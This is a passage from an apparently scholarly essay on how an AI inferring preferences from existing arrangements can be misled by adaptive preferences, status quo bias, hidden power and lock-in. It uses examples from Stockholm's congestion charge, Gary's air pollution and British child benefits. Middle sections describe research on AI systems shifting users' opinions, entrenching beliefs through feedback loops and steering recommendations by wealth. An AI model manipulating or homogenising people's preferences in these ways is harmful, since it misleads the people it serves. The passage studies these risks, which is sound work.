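The mistake becomes B3 if the AI also misses some of the homes a family actually turned down. A family might reject two suburbs with even longer drives to work. If the AI's list includes only the home they chose and some walkable flats they couldn't afford, the chosen home has the longest drive on the list. The AI may then conclude that the family enjoys long drives and recommend a home even farther out.

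Freedman and colleagues suggest giving a robot a long list of options, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. That advice could backfire in Atlanta, because a list of every walkable flat in the region would include many that a given family couldn't afford. They also suggest that the robot check the list with the person, which seems more promising here. A family can usually say which homes they considered, what they could afford and why they turned the others down. If all of those homes were in car-dependent suburbs, the AI can learn which suburb the family liked best, but should remain unsure whether they wanted to live in a suburb at all.

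## Do people come to want what they already have?

A family that has only ever lived in car-dependent suburbs may sincerely dislike the idea of living anywhere else, perhaps because living there shaped what they want. Their honest answers can then mislead an AI. This is strict confounding, as with residents who come to support an old motorway, and it is the hardest kind to correct because asking people what they want doesn't remove it.

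### Sour grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose someone has to share out the grapes and considers only what each animal wants now. Giving them all to the other animals would seem to do the fox no harm. Elster objects that the fox dislikes the grapes only because it never expected to have any, so its dislike can't justify giving it none. An AI would make the same mistake if it denied a district a bus route because the residents, who had never had buses, showed no interest in them.

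The economist Amartya Sen worried that people's adaptation to hardship hides it. *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) discusses a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. About 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect little. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water. They seemed not to resent this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then demanded better services from local officials.

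Sen and Nussbaum therefore judge people's lives by what those people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished. They call these abilities capabilities. An AI that used this approach could notice that a district has no clean water even if nobody complains. But somebody has to decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum wrote a list, while Sen declined to settle on one.

### When the label is wrong

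Adapting to one's circumstances is often healthy. Nussbaum points out that children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better off. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader argues that outsiders often mistake a trade-off for a preference damaged by adaptation. Suppose a woman always eats last and least. She may do this to stay on good terms with in-laws who pay her children's school fees, not because she thinks she deserves less food. Persuading her to demand more could then leave her worse off.

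Uma Narayan's *Minds of Their Own* (2002) describes secluded Muslim women in Delhi who told a researcher that they found veiling restrictive but valued the respect it brought them. An observer who decided that they had simply absorbed their community's rules would miss their objection to veiling and the trade-off they were making.

Calling a preference adaptive can also be disrespectful, because it gives other people an excuse to ignore what someone says. When disabled people say they are happy to be disabled, others often dismiss this as adaptation. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes argues that the same reasoning could be used to dismiss the contentment of almost any group that society treats badly.

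An AI that could freely call preferences adaptive would be especially dangerous. It could accept every answer that supported its plan and explain away the rest, so no answer could show that it was wrong.

### Can anyone tell adaptation from contentment?

Elster proposes looking at what the person was free to do. If someone could have had either option, lack of choice can't explain why they prefer the one they have. An Atlantan who could have afforded a good walkable flat and still chose the suburb passes this test. But failing it proves little, since someone who has never been able to go to the opera might hate it anyway.

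Elster also suggests checking whether a preference reverses. Suppose a woman prefers the countryside while she lives there, the city after she moves to it, and the countryside again after she moves back. Her preference seems to depend on where she lives. If she instead still prefers the city after moving back, she has probably learned something from living in both places.

Other tests rely on the person's own judgement. Ben Colburn's *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) holds that adaptation undermines autonomy when it works only because the person is unaware of it. The fox could hardly keep believing the grapes were sour after admitting why it believed this. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) asks whether people would endorse their preference after reflection, however it arose. An AI could apply both tests by explaining how a preference might have formed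 and asking whether the person still holds it. But the values people use to reflect may come from the same history that shaped the preference.

Under Khader's test, a preference is suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, developed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. The test doesn't flag harmless tastes, and Khader wants outsiders to apply it together with the people concerned. The last criterion requires a prediction, which an AI can make only if it has seen how similar people respond when their conditions change.

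### Preferring whatever is already there

Even people with no hardship to adapt to tend to favour what they have. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named this status quo bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). In one experiment, students imagined inheriting money and chose how to invest it. They chose an investment more often when they read that the money was already in it. From experiments like this, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option chosen by half of people in a neutral choice between two would be chosen by 59% if it were the status quo.

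The effect can be much larger for services that people have lived with. In 1991 Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo published a survey of Californian electricity customers. One group had reliable power, and the other had longer and more frequent cuts. The survey offered both groups several combinations of reliability and price, including roughly what the other group had. About 60% of the customers with reliable power preferred their current service, and only 6% wanted the less reliable one at a 30% discount. But 58% of the customers with unreliable power also preferred what they had, and only 6% would pay 30% more for the reliable service.

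It would be a remarkable coincidence if so many people in both groups had happened to get the service that suited them, but an AI might still conclude that the two groups had opposite tastes. Some of the difference in taste may be real, because people with frequent power cuts may have bought generators or arranged their lives around the cuts.

Defaults, the options people get if they do nothing, cause a related problem. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82% did. Among people who had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. An AI that assumed everyone who didn't agree in the first group had considered donating and decided against it would be wrong about many of them.

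Asking a neutral question can correct for a default, because the default mostly affects how people act on their preferences. It won't correct for adaptation, which changes the preferences themselves.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006, Stockholm began charging drivers to enter or leave the inner city at busy times. Most residents opposed the charge. The mayor had promised not to introduce it, but the Green Party demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys that asked residents how they would vote on the charge.

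| Survey | Situation | Would vote yes, excluding "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Charge back in force after a break | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge well established | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge well established | 68% |

The 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support was usually about three points higher than in the surrounding county. That difference is far too small to explain the change.

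In a referendum in September 2006, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. Some neighbouring municipalities held their own non-binding votes, and when these are added to the city's, the majority is against the charge. The only neighbours that held votes were those where polls already showed opposition, so the combined total isn't representative either. But the difference between the two results shows that the public preference an AI measures depends on where somebody drew the boundary.

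### Why did people change their minds?

The answer affects how much weight an AI should give to the later surveys. If people discovered that the charge worked better than they expected, their later answers are better evidence than their earlier ones. If they would have grown to like almost anything that stayed in place, the later answers are no better.

Eliasson's findings weigh against the first explanation, which most commentators favour. Although traffic across the boundary fell by about 22% and queues shrank considerably, belief in the benefits rose only slightly when the charge began. By 2010 it was back to about its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Support more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion. Beliefs about benefits aren't independent evidence anyway. Maria Börjesson, who studies these charges, told KTH, a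 Stockholm university, that people who like the charge become more likely to believe it works, and the reverse.

Self-interest explains who supported the charge at any one time, but not why support grew. Support rose among people without cars, and from 15% to 53% among drivers who paid often. Some residents may have been relieved that the crowded trains and technical failures they had feared never came. Eliasson thinks this helped, but doubts that it could have raised support so much in every group.

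Eliasson's preferred explanation is that most people had no firm opinion about congestion charges, so they based one on their views about an issue that seemed similar. Before the trial, politicians argued about taxes, freedom and a broken promise. Afterwards, all the main parties accepted the charge, the government set aside the revenue for a new motorway bypass, and the debate became a technical one about prices. *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* found that newspaper coverage and public opinion became more positive at the same time, though the timing doesn't show which influenced the other. If Eliasson is right, both the early opposition and the later support partly reflect how powerful people framed the question.

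The remaining explanation is status quo bias, and the best evidence for it comes from Gothenburg, which introduced a congestion charge in 2013. Hess and Börjesson (2017), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, compared surveys of about 1,500 residents before and after. Excluding the undecided, support rose from 33% to 50%. But people's views on taxes, fairness, the environment and the use of prices hardly changed, and neither did the effect of those views on how they would vote. Hess and Börjesson's estimates imply that someone with the same views had almost 1.9 times the odds of supporting the charge once it existed. The researchers attribute this to acceptance of the status quo. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, also conclude that status quo bias was the main cause.

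This evidence is good, but it works by elimination. Hess and Börjesson account for attitudes and self-interest in their model, then attribute the remaining shift to the status quo. Relief or friendlier newspapers could produce the same shift if they affected everyone about equally.

### What should an AI conclude from Stockholm?

An AI that surveyed Stockholm in 2005, before the city had a congestion charge, would have found that two-thirds of people opposed one. In 2011, with the charge in place, the AI would have found that two-thirds supported the charge, so most people favoured the existing policy in both years.

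If status quo bias caused the whole difference between 34% and 68% in Stockholm, and changed the odds of support by the same factor in each direction, support without the bias would be about 51%, or 56% starting from the 2004 figure of 43%. The same rough calculation gives 41% for Gothenburg. Stockholm still looks more favourable than Gothenburg, but its large majorities on both sides disappear.

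People do not always come to like what they have. *Long-term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* (2018) reports that 55% of Gothenburg's voters chose to abolish the charge in 2014. The city kept it because the revenue was paying for a large infrastructure package, so its survival showed little about what residents wanted. In Stockholm, support for the charge fell from over 70% in 2013 to 60% in 2016, after the city raised the peak charge by 75% and extended the system to an existing bypass. Support for charging drivers on that bypass still rose from 47% to 53% once the charge began.

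New York's early experience is also less clear than Stockholm's. According to NY1 (2025), 51% of voters statewide opposed Manhattan's charge shortly before it began in January 2025, and 29% supported it. In March, 40% wanted to eliminate it and 33% wanted to keep it, though the question had changed. City voters favoured keeping it by 42% to 35%, but TollRoadsNews' *MTA Congestion Pricing Has Gained More Acceptance According To New Poll* (2025) cites another poll from the same week in which city residents opposed it by 54% to 41%. By the summer, Siena College (2025) found that 44% of voters statewide supported eliminating it and 37% opposed doing so.

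An AI can't reliably detect such changes by asking people to remember them. Between 2005 and 2006, the share of Stockholm residents intending to vote yes to congestion charges rose by 19 percentage points. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive that year, but in 2007 only 13% said they had become more positive in 2006. People who have forgotten that they once disagreed can't tell an AI how they came to agree. This is a serious problem for tests that rely on reflection. An AI would do better to record what people want before a change.

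Eliasson also asks whether experts should recommend an unpopular policy because voters will like it later. If later approval were enough to justify a policy, planners could impose almost anything that people get used to. An AI that aimed to satisfy preferences could similarly change what people want instead of giving them what they want.

### When an AI learns from people it has influenced

AI systems can already change people's opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Developers train AI systems on what people say and prefer, so a system may learn opinions that earlier systems helped to form.

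*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could entrench false beliefs. It uses "lock-in" for a belief that becomes dominant and hard to dislodge, not for an arrangement that is hard to leave. In its model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number, and everyone keeps making noisy measurements of it. The AI combines people's beliefs and reports the result, which they use to update their own beliefs. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told the AI, so they count their own evidence twice.

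The group is certain to end up confident in a wrong answer if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

Here $N-1$ is the number of people, $\lambda_1$ is how much the AI trusts each person's stated belief, and $\lambda_2$ is how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.2, the left side is about 4, so each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies their existing confidence by about four. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no effect on what people believe. If both kinds of trust are 0.05, the left side is about 0.25, so the effect of repeated evidence shrinks with each trip and the group finds the right answer.

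The condition may not hold even with millions of users, because people may trust a summary of a large group less than a conversation with a few friends, as Qiu and colleagues note. The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the final answer will be. If 100 people make independent errors, many will cancel out and the group may settle close to the truth. The model is more worrying when everybody starts with the same error, for example because they all grew up beside the same motorway.

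### Is there evidence that this is happening?

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, each playing a person with an opinion on a question from an online debating forum. In every round, another copy summarised the group's opinions, and the simulated people consulted that copy as a trusted expert. Opinions became much less varied on all four questions and ended up near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one simulation, the average began near 0.5 and finished around 0.9. Averaging people's views wouldn't cause this drift, so it must come from how the model summarises opinions or responds to them. Real people might respond differently, and they talk to each other and encounter new evidence.

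The third part of the research used WildChat, a collection of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT over a year. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers also looked at three times the site switched to a newer version of one of these models. After each switch, variety began to fall faster or rise more slowly on their main measure.

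This is weak evidence for the loop. Some other measures gave less consistent results. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two effects were statistically significant. A new version also differs from the old one in many ways, so people may have started using it for different tasks. And the variety of subjects people raise with a chatbot isn't the same as the variety of their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies could run more easily than anyone else.

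### Could an assistant hold people to their past values?

A personal assistant doesn't need millions of users to create a loop. Tomašev and colleagues model people who each have an assistant that learns their values. The assistant's picture of a person, $M$, gradually catches up with the person's current values, $V$:

$$M_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)M_t+\lambda V_t$$

Here $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the person, and $\alpha$ is how strongly it pulls the person towards that picture. Since the picture is always somewhat out of date, the assistant pulls the person towards their past. Meanwhile, the person learns from experience, at rate $w$, which values suit their present conditions.

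Suppose those conditions change at a steady speed $v$, and leave out the influence of friends and random changes of mind. The equations then imply that the person's values lag behind by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Without an assistant, the lag is $v/w$. With $\alpha=0.2$, the lag is five times as long if the assistant updates slowly, at $\lambda=0.05$, but only 1.4 times as long if it updates at $\lambda=0.5$. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend assistants that adapt as people and norms change. They also warn of "trust traps", in which people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, although both have lost touch with their surroundings.

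The model assumes that adjusting to present conditions is good for people, at least in helping them get on in society. Sen's widows had adjusted to their conditions too. If conditions are unjust, an assistant that reminded people of what they used to want could protect them, while one that adapted to their falling expectations would help them settle for less. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society's norms is sometimes morally necessary, but their measure of success doesn't reward it.

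### Restaurants that language models never mention

AI can also influence preferences by affecting which options people know about, without changing anyone's opinion. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five language models for restaurant recommendations in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities. They repeated the requests for 320 invented users who differed in age, income, sex and place of residence. On average, a model never mentioned 94.2% of a neighbourhood's real restaurants to any of these users. Newer models did only slightly better, and giving one of them web search didn't consistently help.

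A model can't list every restaurant, so the researchers also gave each model a fixed list of 100 real ones and told it to pick ten for each user. On average, a model never picked 41.5% of them for any of the 320 users. Random picks would almost certainly have included every restaurant. A model may be right to ignore some restaurants because they are bad, but those in neighbourhoods with fewer online reviews were more likely to be left out, which suggests that the models pick restaurants partly because they have already attracted attention.

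The recommendations also depended on how rich the user was. Given the same lists, the models picked restaurants for the richest users where customers spent more than twice as much as at those they picked for the poorest. Some of this gap might be sensible, since richer people can afford more, but the richest users still got suggestions that cost about $13 more per visit when Chen and colleagues gave all users the same generous budget.

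If people follow such advice, richer people will visit more expensive restaurants, and an AI that later studies their visits will find that they seem to prefer these restaurants. A restaurant that no model mentions will get fewer visits and reviews, which makes the next model less likely to mention it. Chen and colleagues didn't observe whether real people followed the advice or whether later models learned from the results. In their simulation of the effect on spending, customers moved from chains and fast food towards independent restaurants with table service, so the advice didn't simply favour the biggest names.

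## How can influence be told apart from preference?

An arrangement can fail to reflect what some people want even when nothing has distorted their preferences, because other people's wishes may have counted for more. Under the simple rule for when a city keeps its motorway, strong wishes with little influence have the same effect as weak wishes with a lot of influence, so an AI can't tell them apart from the result alone. In the 1950s and 1960s, political scientists who disagreed about who ran American cities looked for a way to separate the two. Economists later worked out a more exact method from a much smaller case, a couple deciding how to spend their money.

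### Who runs a city?

For *Community Power Structure* (1953), Floyd Hunter studied influence in Atlanta by reputation, asking well-informed residents to name the city's most influential people. He concluded that a small group, mostly businessmen, made the important decisions. An AI could easily copy this method by reading what local people write about each other. But residents may only be repeating a popular story, and people asked to name the most powerful will usually name somebody, even in a city that nobody dominates.

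Domhoff's *Who Rules America?* describes how sceptical political scientists studied the cities near their universities to trace who had influenced particular decisions. The most important of these studies was Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), about New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl looked at urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he recorded who had proposed the option that won, who had blocked someone else's proposal and whose proposal had failed. He counted the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. They were mostly different people in each area, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city, a view political scientists call pluralism.

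Another pluralist, Nelson Polsby, argued that an open dispute is close to an experiment, because the two sides want different things and we can see which one gets its way. An AI could learn a lot about influence from such disputes. If a town's landlords have won thirty-six of forty disputes with tenants, they probably have more influence. Even that count would understate the landlords' influence if the tenants had stopped making demands they were sure to lose.

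Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, made this objection to Dahl. They argued that people also have power if they can keep an issue from coming up at all, using an example from Dahl's own book. New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee, worked with a commission of prominent citizens that neither started nor vetoed any of his proposals. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz thought the commission might equally be so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would oppose. Dahl himself had described Lee as skilled at judging what the commission would accept.

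A record without vetoes is about as likely if the commission is powerless as if it is all-powerful, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Another ten years without a veto wouldn't help. An AI would learn more from a single plan that Lee had wanted and quietly dropped.

Bachrach and Baratz still looked for grievances that a researcher could find, even if nobody had taken them to the council. If they found none, they presumed that people agreed with how things were. Steven Lukes, in *Power* (1974), rejected this presumption because powerful people can also shape what others want, so that no grievance ever forms. People then have an adaptive preference that suits somebody else. Lukes points out that any claim about power includes a claim about what people would otherwise have done. A researcher can infer this from the losing side's demand in an open dispute, but needs other evidence when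 nobody complains.

This history is somewhat unfair to Dahl. Baldwin notes in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that *Who Governs?* used six measures of influence and that Bachrach and Baratz criticized only one of them. Dahl had also written about control of the agenda as early as 1953. But the measure they criticized would be the easiest for an AI to calculate from council minutes, so their objection still applies to an AI that relies on it.

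### Dirty air in Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson tried to measure inaction in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes describes in detail. The neighbouring Indiana cities of Gary and East Chicago had equally dirty air and similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, while East Chicago had several steel companies.

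According to Crenson, US Steel delayed action on air pollution for years while doing very little. At first nobody raised the issue, because people expected the company to object. When campaigners raised it, executives agreed the problem was terrible but wouldn't take a position. One campaigner thought an open fight might at least have achieved something. Dahl's method would have recorded hardly any successes for US Steel, because the company seldom took part in the decisions.

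Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities to test whether the pattern was more general. Air pollution was less likely to become a political issue where industry had a reputation for power. This gives Hunter's method some support, since a reputation for power can be a source of power if it discourages people from making demands. Crenson also explains that clean air is particularly easy to keep off the agenda because a few companies pay most of the cost and have good reason to resist, while each resident gains too little to campaign hard for it.

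The pluralists doubted that anyone could test such claims. Polsby pointed out that infinitely many things fail to happen in any city, so a researcher has to choose which of them matter. He thought researchers should study outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted, and that outsiders who made their own list would prejudice the results. Raymond Wolfinger raised a related problem. Suppose a theory predicts that people will demand clean air, and they don't. Their silence doesn't show whether somebody's power has kept them quiet or the theory is wrong about what they want.

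East Chicago partly answers Wolfinger, because it shows what similar people did when no single company dominated their city. But Gary differed in other ways too. It had a strong party organisation, and Crenson found that such organisations often had little interest in clean air because it gave them no specific benefits to hand out.

A bigger difficulty is that people in a city with one main employer have more to lose if that employer cuts production. Gary's residents may have disliked the smoke as much as their neighbours did but been less willing to risk their jobs over it. Lukes assumes that cleaner air would not have meant more unemployment, and Baldwin objects that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". If US Steel would have cut jobs, Gary's situation was like that of a city that keeps a motorway because removing it is too expensive. If the company could easily have afforded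 cleaner air, Gary's silence is better evidence of its power. An AI would need to know what pollution controls cost the mills before it could choose between these explanations.

Lukes suggests looking at what people do when the power over them weakens or they see a way out. For example, many Untouchables, the people at the bottom of India's caste system, converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality. Their conversions are evidence against the assumption, often made by outsiders, that the lower castes accepted the system. Lukes concedes that such evidence is never conclusive. It also usually comes from periods when much else was changing. Economists have used the same idea to study households, where they can calculate what a change in influence should do.

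### What a couple's spending reveals

Suppose a couple has 100 to spend on two goods, $x$ and $y$. If partner $i$ decided alone, they would spend a share $a_i$ of the money on $x$. A common way to represent such tastes is

$$u_i=a_i\ln x+(1-a_i)\ln y$$

The couple chooses $x$ and $y$ to make the weighted sum $w\,u_1+(1-w)\,u_2$ as large as possible, where $w$ is the first partner's influence weight. They will then spend

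$$x=100\,[\,w\,a_1+(1-w)\,a_2\,]$$

An AI sees that they spend 70 on $x$. The next table shows three invented couples who would all do this, and what happens if an outside event changes the first partner's weight to 0.5.

| Couple | First partner's ideal spending on $x$ | Second partner's ideal spending on $x$ | First partner's weight before | Spending on $x$ before | Spending on $x$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
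| Same tastes | 70 | 70 | 0.7 | 70 | 70 |
| Opposite tastes | 100 | 0 | 0.7 | 70 | 50 |
| Somewhat different tastes | 75 | 25 | 0.9 | 70 | 50 |

Before the event, the AI couldn't tell which couple it was observing, however much data it had on their spending. Afterwards it can recognise the couple with the same tastes, because their spending hasn't changed, but it still can't distinguish between the other two. Spending on $x$ changes by $100(a_1-a_2)$ times the change in $w$, so a fall of 20 could come from a moderate loss of influence by someone with extreme tastes or a large loss by someone with milder ones. An AI that knows only that the first partner lost influence can infer that this partner likes $x$ more than the other, but not how much more.

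The method also requires an event that changes influence and nothing else. If the couple's income, the price of $x$ or their tastes changed at the same time, any of these could explain the new spending.

### The British child benefit reform

In the late 1970s, the British government moved a substantial child allowance from fathers to mothers. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) used this change to test whether couples spend as if they were one person. If they do, their spending should depend on their total income and not on which partner receives it. This is hard to test with ordinary data, because most differences in income have causes that also affect spending. For example, a woman who takes an office job will earn more, but she may also need new clothes for work.

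After the reform, families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that who receives money affects how a family spends it. An AI that saw only a family's earlier clothing bills might have taken them as evidence of what the whole family wanted, when they partly reflected how much say each parent had.

The reform applied to all families with children, so Lundberg and colleagues had no unaffected families for comparison. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?: Further Evidence*, looked at childless couples, who received no allowance before or after the reform. Their spending on women's clothing had also risen relative to men's, so fashion or prices may explain some of the original result. Hotchkiss could not rule out either explanation. Later research covered many more goods and found that children and mothers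 gained at fathers' expense, without similar changes among childless couples.

A second British reform allowed a better comparison. Before 2003, the state usually paid a tax credit for low-paid families through the wages of the main earner, typically the father. It then moved the part meant for children to whichever parent mainly looked after them. The total amount hardly changed. *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption* (Fisher, 2014) compared these families with middle-income families, who were much less affected. The low-income families began to spend relatively more on toys, games and musical instruments, and less on gambling. But some of the largest changes were in spending on the whole family, which rose for homes and fell for holidays, and it isn't clear whether children were better off as a result.

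These effects were modest and didn't show up in broad spending categories. An AI that looked only at totals could have concluded that the two parents wanted the same things. The name of a payment may matter too, since parents may feel they should spend a "child" tax credit on their children. This would explain the toys, but not the shift towards women's clothing in the 1970s.

The partners may have different tastes even if their spending doesn't change. *Distributional effects in household models* considers couples in which each partner separately chooses how much to pay towards things they share. Suppose both partners pay part of the heating bill, and the government moves £10 a week from one to the other. The partner who lost £10 can pay £10 less towards the heating, and the other can pay £10 more. Each then has as much left for their own purchases as before, so nothing else changes, however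 much their tastes differ. Unchanged spending is evidence of shared tastes only if the event changed who had influence.

### Algorithms that estimate influence weights

Researchers have recently begun to build similar methods for groups of machines. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, use the example of several drones that a radar is tracking. Each drone has its own goals, but the group has to stay below a shared limit on how easy it is to detect. If the drones coordinate, their movements at time $t$ will solve

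$$\max_{\beta_1,\dots,\beta_M}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\mu_i f_i(\beta_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_t^{\top}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\beta_i\le 1$$

Here $\beta_i$ describes what drone $i$ does, $f_i$ is how much that drone values it, and $\mu_i$ is the drone's influence weight. The radar signal $\alpha_t$ determines how much of the shared limit each kind of movement uses.

The algorithm first checks whether the drones' choices under different signals are consistent. This extends a test that economists use for shoppers. If someone buys apples when pears cost less, and pears when apples cost less, no fixed taste for fruit explains both purchases. If the drones pass the test, the algorithm constructs a set of utility functions that would produce the observed behaviour. It can then estimate the weights from how the group responds to a new signal. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest that the weights could show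 which drone leads the group.

This is the couple's problem with more members and many more changes in conditions. Solving it relies on seeing what each drone does separately. Lundberg and colleagues had a similar advantage, since it is usually clear whether a coat is for a man, a woman or a child. An AI interpreting a city lacks that advantage with a motorway, because everyone gets the same one and nobody can divide it into the part the drivers chose and the part the neighbours chose.

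Another problem is that the estimated weights depend on how the algorithm has scaled each drone's utility. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, explains that choices can identify only a set of possible utility functions. As with the neighbours' gains and weights in the motorway example, doubling $f_i$ and halving $\mu_i$ changes nothing an observer could see. The choice of scale may not affect predictions of what the drones will do next, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether a city has treated somebody unfairly.

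### Why lock-in breaks the method

Snow and Krishnamurthy assume that a coordinated group behaves efficiently, in the sense that no member could do better without another doing worse. This assumption makes the weights useful. Under standard mathematical conditions, every efficient outcome can be explained by some set of weights, but no set of positive weights can explain an outcome if all members would prefer the same alternative.

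Lock-in can produce such outcomes. In the valley where farmers keep spraying because their neighbours do, they might all be better off if everyone stopped. If so, an algorithm that assumes efficiency has to conclude, wrongly, that some farmer does at least as well with the spraying as without it. It may then explain why the others put up with the spraying by giving that farmer a large weight, when the real cause is a failure to coordinate.

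Ignoring switching costs causes a different error. In the earlier example, the neighbours would gain 3,000 from losing the motorway and the drivers would lose 2,000, but the city keeps it because removal costs 1,500. An AI that left out this cost could explain the city's decision only by assuming that the city gave the neighbours' interests at most two-thirds of the weight it gave the drivers', although the city had weighted everyone equally.

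Snow and Krishnamurthy also provide a measure of how far a group's behaviour is from passing their test, which should reveal some of these errors. But it can't reveal them in a group that never changes what it does, because the test detects contradictions between choices made under different conditions. A valley that sprays the same amount every year shows no such contradictions.

*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes an approach that doesn't require the group as a whole to be efficient. It looks for payoffs that minimise each player's regret, which is how much they could have gained by acting differently while everyone else carried on as before. This approach fits the valley better, because no farmer would gain by stopping alone. But as with the hunters of stags and hares, it doesn't show whether the farmers would be happier if they all stopped.

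The most informative choices may also be the rarest. Bergerault and colleagues explain that the possible error in an exact estimate of a player's rewards grows as the player's least likely action becomes rarer. If a city demolishes a motorway only once a century, an AI will have very little evidence of what would lead the city to demolish one.

### Would it be easier to ask each person?

An AI could avoid estimating past influence by learning each person's preferences separately and then choosing how much weight to give each person. But this gives people a reason to mislead it. For example, one flatmate might want the thermostat at 19 degrees and another might want it at 23. If the AI averages their requests and the first flatmate asks for 19, the second can get 23 by asking for 27.

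*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) studies a robot that learns from several people's demonstrations and then acts for all of them. It applies a theorem from voting theory to the case where people care much more about what the robot does later than about the demonstrations. In that case, if the robot's method involves no chance, demonstrating honestly is guaranteed to be best for everyone only if one person decides everything or the robot has just two possible courses of action. In a simulation with two people, one did best by demonstrating honestly when the other had similar tastes, but by misleading the robot when their tastes were very different.

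Fickinger and colleagues found that people have less reason to mislead the robot if the demonstrations affect them. A flatmate might ask for 23 degrees after all if asking for 27 meant living at 27 for a month. Learning from the status quo has this advantage, since people usually had to live with what they built and weren't trying to influence an AI. They may behave less naturally once they know that an AI is using their surroundings to decide what they get next.

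### Does American policy follow the rich?

The best-known attempt to measure influence from outcomes is Martin Gilens's study of the whole United States, described in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026). Gilens collected survey answers about 1,779 possible policies from 1981 to 2002. He estimated how many people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income supported each policy, then checked whether it became law within four years.

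Policies with more support were more likely to become law, whichever group the support came from. But the groups mostly wanted the same things. The views of the 90th percentile correlated at 0.94 with those of the 50th and at 0.84 with those of the 10th. At a correlation of 0.94, estimating two groups' separate influence takes roughly nine times as much data as it would if their views were unrelated.

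Gilens therefore looked only at policies where two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. On these policies, the government seemed to respond to the well-off and hardly at all to anyone else. In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. Gilens (2015) explains in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that average citizens still often get the policies they want, but mainly because richer people want them too.

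Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, stresses that this is a causal claim based on data in which wealthy and average citizens want much the same things. Enns thinks that looking only at disagreements created a statistical illusion called Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The invented policies below show how this works.

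| Policy | Support among the rich | Support among the poor | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, which the rich like more | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| 2, which the rich like more | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| 3, which the poor like more | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 4, which the poor like more | 60% | 80% | 30% |

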